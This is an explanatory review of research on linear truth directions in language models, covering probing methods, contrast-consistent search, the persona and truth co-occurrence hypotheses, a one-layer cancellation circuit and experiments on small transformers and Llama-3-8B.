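# The truth co-occurrence hypothesis and the origin of linear truth encodings in language models

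## The discovery of truth directions and the first explanations, 2022 to 2024

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal state along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers found such directions between 2022 and 2024, some of them in models trained only to predict text. That text included both encyclopedias and conspiracy sites, with no labels showing which sentences were true. Yet a very simple classifier that reads only the model's internal state can often tell a true statement, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", from a false one, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model predicts better if it tracks whether the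 text so far is true. Parts of this explanation had been proposed earlier.

### Activations and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network to lower the language-modeling loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over an enormous amount of text. This loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if a document continues with a vaccine hoax, the model lowers its loss by predicting the hoax.

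The network itself is a stack of layers. At each token and each layer it holds a vector of numbers, the activation. Each layer adds its output to this running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property off an activation. It multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability:

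p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here x is the activation, θ the vector of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights θ define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far along it an activation lies. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the middle layers of image classifiers. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large classifier could compute the property itself, while a linear one can do little more than detect what the model already represents along a direction. A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

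### Contrast-consistent search

The obvious way to find a truth direction is to label a few hundred statements and fit a probe to the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to avoid labels because people may one day be unable to grade a model's outputs. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead looks for a direction that does not classify both a statement and its negation as true.

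Burns and colleagues wrote out each yes-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and recorded the model's activation for each version. The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest. To remove the other difference, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

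A linear probe then turns each normalized activation into a probability that the text is true. Two penalties shape the probe:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss penalizes a pair whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Both losses are needed because each one alone can be minimized by a useless probe. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every text has a consistency loss of 0, but its confidence loss is 0.25 per pair, compared with 0.01 for a probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.1. A probe that calls every text false, assigning each a probability of 0, has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1 per pair. CCS minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs. To answer a question, it averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

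The loss does not determine which end of the direction is "true". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one. They also sketched a way to choose between the readings without labels, but did not use it for their headline results.

CCS was tested on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The averages given here leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS reached 71.2% accuracy on average. Zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model and taking the likelier answer, reached 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the model's activations with access to the labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the supervised probe. Its accuracy also varied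 with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of zero-shot prompting.

The four-point gain was modest, but it was surprising that CCS could compete at all without labels or access to the model's answers. Directions that CCS found on one task often worked on another. Trained on Amazon reviews alone, it averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. Even the single direction of greatest variation among the differences between paired activations, found without the CCS loss, gave 70.1%. Something related to truth was evidently prominent in the activations.

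It is less clear how far this bears on the puzzle, because several of the models had been trained on labelled tasks after their text training. UnifiedQA, for example, had been trained on questions paired with correct answers. GPT-J, the only one of the six trained solely to predict the next token, reached 61.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

### The Geometry of Truth

Other researchers went back to training probes on labelled data. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small multi-layer network on activations from two language models. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. In the same year, Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each attention head, one of the units with which a model moves information between tokens. To make the model's answers more truthful, they then shifted the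 activations of the most informative heads in the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. Critics soon found that some of these early probes failed on statements containing "not", which raised the suspicion that the probes were detecting something that merely accompanies truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their study around that suspicion. They used fixed templates to write plain statements that place a city in a country, translate a Spanish word into English or compare two numbers, along with negations and combinations of these. The statements within a dataset differ in almost nothing but their facts, while the datasets differ from each other in almost every way. They ran the statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

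Marks and Tegmark first had to find which activations to study. They gave a model a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and had it judge whether the statement was true. Then they ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and copied activations from the second run into the first, one token and one layer at a time. Three groups of activations shifted the model's judgment. One was at the city's name, another was at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer, and the third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the third group as holding a summary of the statement, including whether it was true.

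Their first evidence came from plotting these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, found with principal component analysis. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. The direction that separated them sometimes depended on the type of statement. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in the 13B model but along the same direction in the 70B model. For city statements and their negations, the 13B model's directions were opposed in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that early layers represent a simpler feature, such as how closely "Beijing" and "China" are associated, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

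Transfer between datasets supplied the second line. Alongside ordinary logistic regression Marks and Tegmark used a probe that needs no fitting, the difference-in-means or "mass-mean" probe. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression finds a boundary that splits the data well, but that boundary may tilt to avoid interference from another feature, in which case the probe misses the direction in which truth varies. The difference in means avoids this tilt. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, whichever probing technique the researchers used. A comparison such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" seems to share little with a Spanish translation other than being true.

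In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of the same statements, without a language model, and the results support that reading. When trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, these classifiers reached 49% accuracy, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes' scores within the number datasets are weaker evidence, because the wording-only classifiers also reached 97 to 99% there.

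The truth probes pick up more than how probable a sentence is. In the negated datasets, false statements tend to be more probable than true ones. For example, the 70B model rates France as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets where truth and probability diverge.

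For the third line of evidence, they intervened on the model's activations. They showed a model two labelled translations and a third to judge, then added the truth direction to the activations of a false statement or subtracted it from those of a true one. A score of 0 means the verdict did not change. A score of 1 means the model judged the false statement true as confidently as it would an actual true statement, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for changing the verdict from false to true and 0.97 for changing it from true to false. The logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52.

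The intervention results are messier than the transfer results. The direction from paired number comparisons, which classified translations very well, scored only 0.26 and 0.53 in the 13B model. The direction from merely likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. All the interventions used Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so they show that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents truth rather than plausibility. The transfer results are stronger evidence that it represents truth, though Marks and Tegmark noted that statements this simple cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

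### Two early explanations

Burns and colleagues offered an early explanation. They reasoned that language models imitate text whether or not it is correct, so a model that has just read falsehoods should expect more of them. To test CCS on a misled model, they put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of their models, but UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). They also found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, which weakens the test, since UnifiedQA may have coped badly with an unfamiliar format.

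In December 2022, Collin Burns used this reasoning to argue that truth directions should exist. A model given true text should predict that more true text will follow. To do so, it must represent that the text so far is true, just as representing that a review is angry helps it predict the rest of the review. Truth would then be a useful feature, and training tends to produce useful features. This is the core of the later truth co-occurrence hypothesis, though Burns stated it informally and did not measure how strongly true statements cluster in real text.

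Burns guessed that the models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true. He expected that only future systems that know more than people do would have a separate feature for what the model itself takes to be true. He also granted that the truth of a given sentence might not be useful enough for a model to compute it consistently.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, offered a fuller account and ran experiments on it. Sources such as the BBC, the US public-health agency CDC and the conspiracy site InfoWars each have their own beliefs and style, so a model that recognizes the source can predict what comes next. But no source covers every subject, so modeling each one separately would not give the model a general notion of truth. The persona hypothesis is that sources fall into groups, and the model learns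 each group as a persona. Sources that tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, which the model can use to group them. It infers the persona from context, represents it in its activations and continues the text as that persona would. According to the hypothesis, this works only if truthful sources have such features in common.

If the model infers a persona from context, its activations should indicate whether an answer will be truthful before the model generates it. Joshi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe applied only to activations from the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65% at the best layer, modestly better than chance. The score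 rose as the model processed more of the question. Joshi and colleagues thought the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to one set of TruthfulQA questions and tested it on factually unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets gave no improvement, so practice with the format does not explain the gain. A quarter of the training data worked about as well as all of it. These results suggest that the model switched to a manner of answering it already had. They acknowledged that the model could instead have learned that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the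 margin of error, though untruthful training still cut it to 31%.

This evidence does not test the condition about the training data, because nobody can recreate the internet without its truthful sources. Joshi and colleagues therefore made a small dataset of arithmetic equations and trained a four-layer model on it from scratch. Every equation begins with a token that names its source. Each operator has a true and a false meaning, so an operator applied to 3 and 2 might truly give 5 (addition) and falsely give 1 (subtraction). In one version of the dataset, which has a truthful persona, two sources use the true meaning at least 80% of the time for all operators, and two others use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each source is truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of sources stands out as truthful.

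They trained probes to predict, from the model's activations at the equals sign, whether it was about to answer truthfully, then tested the probes on operators they had not been trained on. At every number of operators tried, the probes scored higher when the model's training data contained a truthful persona. Their results varied more when it did not. In a related set-up, the model saw some sources use three operators and had to answer as those sources on a fourth. With a persona in the data, it gave true answers for a reliable source and false answers for an unreliable one. Without a persona, it answered falsely for the most reliable source, because the most similar source in training had been wrong about that operator.

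Linear probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activation at the equals sign, with 79 to 100% accuracy, compared with 24 to 48% for answers to an unrelated operation. The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that suits the source. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) places the hypothesis in a line of work that now treats a chatbot's assistant character as one persona selected from many.

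By 2024, there were two related reasons why tracking truth might help a model, and experiments in the arithmetic world had shown that the make-up of the training data matters. Neither Burns nor Joshi and colleagues had shown how a network computes the truth signal. In the arithmetic world, the first token identifies the source, so the model can learn how reliable that source is without checking any equations. The sentence "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" has no such token, and it has the same style as the true sentences around it. To classify it, a network has to retrieve Denver's location and compare it with the one stated. The persona experiments do not show where or how the network makes that comparison.

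The linearity of truth encodings was also unexplained. Burns expected a linear encoding because neural networks often represent features as directions, but that regularity also needs explaining. Joshi and colleagues used linear probes throughout and did not ask why they worked. In October 2025, Ravfogel and colleagues still described the mechanism behind truth directions as unclear.

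## The 2025 hypothesis and a one-layer model that computes truth

According to the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. Burns had made this argument informally. Ravfogel and colleagues added an artificial world in which one can calculate how much tracking truth improves prediction, and a network small enough to trace number by number.

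They describe their hypothesis as closely related to the persona hypothesis, but the two differ in what the training data must contain. The persona account requires truthful sources to share features, and the arithmetic data of Joshi and colleagues also named each source. The co-occurrence account needs no source labels or stylistic cues. False statements may look exactly like true ones, as long as they tend to appear near other false statements. To use this pattern, a model has to compare a statement with what it has memorized. The accounts overlap somewhat, because Joshi and colleagues counted agreement on certain facts among the features that truthful sources might share, so the 2025 setting could be seen as a case of the persona account in which truthfulness is the only shared feature.

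### The artificial data

Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. "France Paris Italy Rome", for instance, contains two statements about capitals. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each example, the generator draws a truth bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ, the true rate. If T = 1, both attributes are correct. If T = 0, the generator picks both at random, which might give "France Rome Japan Cairo".

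Ravfogel and colleagues chose artificial data because truth in natural text is correlated with style, topic and word frequency, and a probe might detect any of those instead. In the version they analyze mathematically, N subjects are matched one to one with N attributes, and all are equally common. "Paris" therefore occurs as often in false examples as in true ones, and T can be inferred only from the pairing of x with y, not from any single token.

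In this setup, the "true" attribute is the one that follows a subject most often in training. With ρ = 0.8 and 20 attributes, it follows its subject 81% of the time, and each of the other attributes does so 1% of the time. If the generator had usually paired France with Rome, "France Rome" would count as true and the network would learn the same mechanism. The model can therefore explain how a network separates common assertions in its training text from rare ones, whether or not the common ones are correct.

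The false attributes are random, so no particular falsehood becomes common enough to compete with the truth. Real misconceptions recur, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that this matters. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59% of the total probability it gave to that solution and all the possible errors. When one consistent false rule produced the errors, the share was about 49%. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. A differently designed false rule left a modest preference for the correct solution, so consistency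 alone does not determine the outcome. Krestnikov measured the models' predictions but did not look for truth directions.

### What knowing the truth bit is worth

The truth bit T can help the model predict only y′. When the model predicts y, it has seen only x, which is equally likely to begin a true or a false example. The second subject, x′, is random regardless of T. When the model predicts y′, it has already seen x and y, so it can compare y with g(x).

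Suppose the model has memorized every correct attribute and the number of attributes, |A|, is very large. If it ignores T, it does best by giving g(x′) probability ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all the attributes. On a true example, its loss is log(1/ρ). On a false one, the attribute that appears has probability (1 − ρ)/|A|, so the loss is log|A| + log(1/(1 − ρ)).

A model that knows T can give g(x′) a probability of 1 when T = 1, for a loss of 0. When T = 0 it spreads its probability evenly, for a loss of log|A|. No model can avoid that last cost, because the attribute really is random, and it drops out of the comparison. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur leaves

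loss without T − loss with T = ρ log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log(1/(1 − ρ)) = H₂(ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty in a coin toss that comes up heads with probability ρ. It is largest at ρ = 0.5, where knowing T saves a full bit. The saving is about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and about 0.011 bits at ρ = 0.999.

These savings are small, but they are a large share of the loss. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, knowing T cuts the average loss on y′ from about 0.17 bits to 0.09. Most of the saving comes from the one example in a hundred that is false, where a model that ignores T incurs an extra 6.6 bits of loss because its confidence is misplaced.

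So a model in this world would benefit from tracking truth. The calculation doesn't show whether the model would learn to do so in training, or why the resulting signal should be linear.

### The circuit

To answer those questions, Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed a network with a single attention layer followed by layer normalization. Each of its activations has 4N + 3 entries, and each entry has a fixed meaning. Every token has an input entry, which marks its presence, and an output entry, which holds its score as a candidate for the next token. The other three entries mark the position in the text. Write e(z) for the vector with a 1 in token z's input entry and 0 everywhere else, u(z) for the vector with a 1 in its output entry, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three positions. At position t, the network computes

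v = e(z_t) + p_t + (1/t) · Σ W(e(z_s) + p_s), summed over s = 1 to t

The first two terms are the current token and its position. The sum is the contribution of attention. Most transformers learn how much weight to give each earlier token, but this one gives equal weight to every token so far. Training changes only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes. The network then divides v by its length, ‖v‖, and converts the output entries into probabilities. (Standard layer normalization also subtracts the average entry.)

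One can think of W as a memory. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that a weight matrix can store pairs of vectors, so that multiplying it by one member of a pair returns the other. They also showed that training on next-token prediction writes such pairs, and strengthens a pair as long as the model underestimates how often the second token follows the first. One would therefore expect W to link France to Paris. The matrix that Ravfogel and colleagues found after training contains that link and three others:

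We(x) = −α₁e(x) + β₁u(g(x))

We(y) = α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂u(y)

The four coefficients are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that attribute y belongs to. The subject France raises the score of Paris and subtracts from France's own input entry. The attribute Paris adds to France's input entry and lowers the score of Paris. The position vectors add a uniform shift that either raises the scores of all attributes and lowers those of all subjects, or does the reverse.

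The contributions of subject and attribute therefore cancel when y = g(x), completely if α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂ and partly otherwise. If y is wrong, they involve different entries, so nothing cancels. The table gives the activation at the second token for a true and a false statement, with all four coefficients set to 1. The halves come from averaging over two tokens.

| Entry | "France Paris" | "France Rome" |
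|---|---|---|
| Input entry of the current token | 1 | 1 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input entry of France | 0 | −½ |
| Input entry of Italy | 0 | ½ |
| Output entry of Paris | 0 | ½ |
| Output entry of Rome | 0 | −½ |
| Length of the vector | √2 | √3 |
| Position 2 after normalization | 0.707 | 0.577 |

The position entry is 1 for both statements before normalization. Dividing by the vector's length turns it into 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 for the true statement and 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 for the false one. Every other true or false pair gives the same two values, so a linear probe that reads only this entry, with a threshold of 0.642, classifies all of them correctly.

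The entry behind this truth direction has nothing to do with truth until normalization rescales it. The network computes its probabilities from the output entries alone, so moving a normalized activation along the position direction would not change them. The truth direction is a by-product of the change in length, which does affect the prediction.

### Why the network needs normalization

Theorem 2 shows that the signal at the second token depends on normalization. Its first part states that without normalization, no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones at that token. For example, swapping the attributes of the true statements "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" gives the false statements "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Before normalization, each activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. The two pairs contain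 the same subjects and attributes, so their activations have the same total, and so do a linear probe's scores. If both true statements scored above the threshold and both false ones below it, the true pair would have a higher total score, which is impossible. The argument holds for any value matrix, so training cannot remove this limitation.

This limit does not apply to length, because length depends on how the subject's contribution a and the attribute's contribution b relate. The squared length of a + b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b, and the product a·b is −(α₁α₂ + β₁β₂) when the attribute is correct and 0 when it is not. The network compares the stated attribute with the memorized one through this product. Normalization then makes the result available to a linear probe. This is the second part of the theorem, that a separator exists whenever α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ is not zero.

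The theorem also gives a minimum margin, the distance between each class and the threshold, but the published proof contains a slip. Ravfogel and colleagues include the factor of ½ from averaging in the two activations but omit it when they compute their lengths. With all coefficients set to 1, their formula gives a length of √6 for the false activation and a margin of 0.149, while the network's definition gives √3 and 0.065. True and false statements are still separable, but by a smaller margin than the published formula implies.

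### From length to confidence

The truth signal becomes useful at the third token, x′, where the network predicts y′. Attention now averages over x, y and x′. The new subject, x′, raises the score of its attribute, g(x′), but the first subject, x, also raises the score of g(x).

After a true statement, y cancels some or all of that unwanted score. Theorem 1 shows that g(x′) then scores higher than every other candidate, by at least the smaller of β₁ and β₂ divided by 3‖v‖. After a false statement, g(x) and g(x′) tie for the highest score. In "France Rome Japan", for example, nothing cancels the score of Paris, and the network cannot favor the more recent subject because attention is uniform, so Paris and Tokyo get equal probabilities.

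The longer vector also shrinks every score before the network turns scores into probabilities, which flattens the distribution. With 20 subjects, all four coefficients set to 10 and no position terms in W, the network gives the correct attribute a probability of about 97% after a true statement. After a false one, it gives about 36% each to g(x) and g(x′). Since y′ is random, the ideal prediction after a false statement is 5% for each of the 20 attributes, so the circuit achieves only part of the possible reduction in loss.

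Ravfogel and colleagues point out that pretrained models adjust their confidence in a similar way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. These neurons write large values along directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores. The values lengthen the activation, so the final layer normalization scales all the scores down, and the model becomes less confident while its top choice rarely changes. The input entries in the one-layer network also add length but hold no scores. This parallel supports the link from length to confidence, but it is not evidence that pretrained models detect false statements by cancellation, because the paper examined confidence in general, not truth.

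### How training builds the matrix

Theorem 3 explains why gradient descent would produce these four links. It covers a simplified network without position vectors, in which W starts at zero and changes in three large steps. The first two reduce the loss on y given x, and the third reduces the loss on y′ given the three tokens before it.

The first step stores the facts, so that France raises the score of Paris. The second strengthens this link and also makes France subtract from its own input entry. Normalization causes this subtraction because it fixes the length of the final vector. The score of Paris can grow only by taking up a larger share of the vector, and the input entry of France takes up part of it.

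The third step adds the attribute's contributions. In the true example "France Paris Italy", the next token is Rome. France contributes a score for Paris and a negative input entry, neither of which helps to predict Rome. Both add to the vector's length, which reduces the score of Rome. In true examples, Paris always accompanies France, so the gradient changes what Paris contributes to cancel both effects. Paris now adds to France's input entry and lowers the score of Paris.

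False examples contribute almost nothing to this. Their attributes are independent of their subjects, so their updates are spread over all N² possible pairs, while true examples repeatedly reinforce the same N pairs. For a given ρ, the contribution of false examples to any entry of W shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the four links keep a fixed size. Training on true statements therefore creates the cancellation, and false statements can then be distinguished because their parts don't cancel.

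This fits awkwardly with the entropy argument. If every training example were true, knowing T would give no benefit, since H₂(1) = 0, yet the three steps would still produce the same matrix. Theorem 3 therefore shows that the circuit can begin to form because it removes interference from the previous statement, even without a reward for tracking truth. That reward might still determine whether the circuit survives longer training, which a three-step analysis cannot settle. The theorem also assumes a hand-chosen order of steps and fixed embeddings and attention. A network that learned its attention could remove the interference more simply by giving the first statement no weight.

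## The experiments, from artificial facts to pretrained models

In the artificial world, a false statement always comes with another unreliable one, so tracking truth helps the model. If false statements don't cluster in natural text, a model trained on natural text gains nothing from tracking truth in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for clustering in real articles before they trained more realistic networks and examined two pretrained models.

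### Clustering in real articles

Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-Fact, a corpus that labels every event mention by whether the event happened. From the 2,913 articles in its training portion, they kept the 71,274 mentions with a definite label and sorted them into "certain-true" and "certain-false". Of these, 2.09% were certain-false. If certain-false mentions were spread randomly across articles, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice that. They concluded that false assertions tend to cluster in the same articles.

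The labels record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is correct, so the measurement shows that negated events cluster rather than falsehoods. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines the label behind "certain-false" as an event "certain not to happen or have happened". Annotators judged this from the text alone and marked the words that supported the label, such as "did not". In one example, a driver braked but "was unable to stop" in time. The event "stop" receives the label because it did not happen, though the sentence may be true. By the same rule, an article that wrongly reported an attack would contribute a certain-true mention.

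The corpus is also unlikely to contain many falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues call its documents news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which describes the underlying collection, identifies them as Wikipedia articles. The annotation rules may also have added some clustering. Under one rule, when annotators labelled an event as not having happened, they gave its preconditions the same label, which spreads the label within an article.

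Even at face value, the clustering is weak. If one mention in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%, whereas in the artificial world a false first statement guarantees that the second attribute is random. One label in the corpus removes about 0.0003 bits of uncertainty about another, compared with 0.15 bits in an artificial world with the same share of false examples. A model could add up evidence over a whole article, which has about 24 such mentions on average, but the incentive would still be much smaller than in the experiments.

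The premise may well be true, since conspiracy sites contain many false claims and encyclopedias contain mostly true ones, but this measurement does not establish it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) raises the same question about grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and suggests checking the public training data of the Pythia and OLMo models. Those data could also show whether false claims cluster.

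### The one-layer model with learned embeddings and attention

The network analyzed mathematically had hand-built token vectors (embeddings) and fixed attention. In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters instead. The artificial world had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, but each activation had only 256 entries, so tokens could no longer each have their own entries. With ρ set to 0.99, they trained the model on 50,000 batches of 128 examples and repeated the run with five random seeds. During training, they fitted linear probes to tell true examples from false ones, using equal numbers of each.

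Learning happened in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1, whether the first statement was true or false. The truth direction appeared much later and quite abruptly, at around 7,500 batches, when the model had seen about a million examples, roughly 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after a false first statement. This timing fits the idea that the reduction in loss produces the truth direction, but the two changes could coincide without one causing the other.

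The trained network also seems to use a version of the cancellation circuit. At the second subject, x′, attention roughly averages the first subject and its attribute. Along the main direction of variation, a subject's embedding is approximately the negative of its correct attribute's embedding, so a true pair nearly cancels. Probes did no better than guessing before normalization but succeeded after it. But the value matrix no longer holds the whole memory, because training stores part of it in the embeddings. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values and used only 32 subjects, the value matrix had nearly the same structure as in the hand-built network. With learned embeddings, the structure partly disappeared and varied more from run to run.

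In the hand-built network, the truth signal is already present at the first attribute, y, where the statement ends. In the trained one-layer network, probes reached an average AUC of only 0.57 at y, against 0.91 at x′. The signal is needed only at x′, so computing it earlier would bring little benefit. In real models, however, Marks and Tegmark found truth directions at the end of the statement. Three-layer models are closer to this result, since in four of five runs the model computed the signal at y and then copied it to x′ in a later layer.

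The truth direction survived most other changes to the set-up. With 4,096 subjects instead of 512, the AUC at x′ was still 0.86. It fell to chance only when activations had as few as 32 entries. Raising the true rate delayed the truth direction but did not prevent it, even at ρ = 0.999. The delay fits the entropy calculation, in which the saving shrinks as ρ approaches 1. A simpler possible cause is that the model needs ten times as much training to see the same number of false examples. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the timing.

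### Training on true examples alone

At ρ = 1, a truth direction forms in networks with fixed attention, as Theorem 3 suggests, but not in networks with learned attention. The fixed-attention networks also become less confident when they are later given a false statement.

Ravfogel and colleagues give a partial explanation. They assume that the value matrix has already stored the facts and that attention starts out equal across tokens. In "France Paris Italy", France still adds to the score of Paris, and gradient descent reduces that interference by shifting attention towards Italy. Once France and Paris have almost no weight, the activation at Italy contains no information about whether they match, so a probe there fails.

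As they acknowledge, this does not explain why a truth direction still forms when ρ is slightly below 1. At ρ = 0.999, 999 of every 1,000 examples push attention away from the first statement. The remaining example may outweigh the others because a model that has memorized the facts has almost no loss on true examples, so they barely change its weights. On a false example, the same model confidently predicts the wrong token, and the large loss produces a large update.

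The fixed-attention result shows that a truth direction can form without co-occurrence, at least in a network that cannot ignore the previous statement. The learned-attention result shows that a network that can ignore that statement needs some false examples to form one. It does not show that those examples must cluster, because lowering ρ from 1 to 0.999 adds both falsehoods and a perfect correlation between the first statement and the second.

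A control could separate the effect of correlated truth from that of the mere presence of falsehoods. It would keep the share of false statements the same but draw the truth of each statement independently, so that a false first statement would not make a false second one more likely. According to the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, tracking truth would then not help prediction, and a network with learned attention should not develop a truth direction. If it did, the presence of falsehoods would be enough to produce one. Ravfogel and colleagues assumed a perfect correlation throughout. They report neither this control nor any test with an intermediate correlation, which natural text presumably has.

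The outcome of the control seems easy to predict for a one-layer network, because nothing else in its training rewards using the first statement. It is harder to predict for a large model trained on natural text, where comparing a claim with memorized facts is useful for many other reasons. For example, a sentence that contradicts a well-known fact may be the start of a joke or a correction.

### Small transformers trained on CounterFact

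To move closer to realistic models, Ravfogel and colleagues next replaced the artificial tokens with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual assertions, such as which language a person speaks or where someone was born. They took its 25 most common relations and made a false version of each assertion by swapping in a different attribute from the same relation. They then paired true assertions with true ones and false with false, making 99% of the pairs true. They trained small transformers on these pairs, with two attention heads per layer and the feedforward blocks that the one-layer network lacked.

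The models again memorized the facts quickly, then developed a truth direction and became less certain after false statements. For the relation that links people to their field of work, the final layer separated true from false statements almost perfectly by the end of training. In the shallowest model, the probe's score rose, dipped and rose again. The speed of memorization was about the same across relations and model sizes, but the time at which confidence fell after false statements varied.

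These results show that ordinary transformer parts and English wording do not prevent a truth direction from forming. They are not evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, because Ravfogel and colleagues built the clustering into the data. Each model also learned only one relation, so it could not develop a direction shared across relations, such as languages and birthplaces. The researchers leave generalization between relations to future work.

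They list other ways their data differs from natural text. A model that stores many relations must map France to Paris when the text is about capitals and to the euro when it is about currencies. Real facts also constrain each other. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and nobody is both alive and dead. Finally, false statements in natural text are not random.

Krestnikov found that models can assign consistent errors as much probability as the truth, in natural text as well as in mathematics. He trained models on an even mix of original Wikipedia paragraphs and altered copies with the same substitutions everywhere, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models assigned the original paragraph a higher probability than its altered copy in only 46 to 49% of cases.

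### Llama-3-8B after false sentences

Llama-3-8B is a pretrained model from Meta whose training data was not designed to suit the hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether it still behaves like the small models. They gave it CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak, preceded by other sentences that were all true or all false, and measured the probability of the correct final word. The correct word was about 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

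They then tested whether the truth direction plays a part in this. Probes separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers, and did best at layer 11. At that layer they multiplied the difference-in-means direction by three and added it to every token's activation. This steering tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences, where it partly reversed the damage. This suggests that the direction influences the model's answers. They do not report a comparison with steering along a random direction, which would make the result more convincing.

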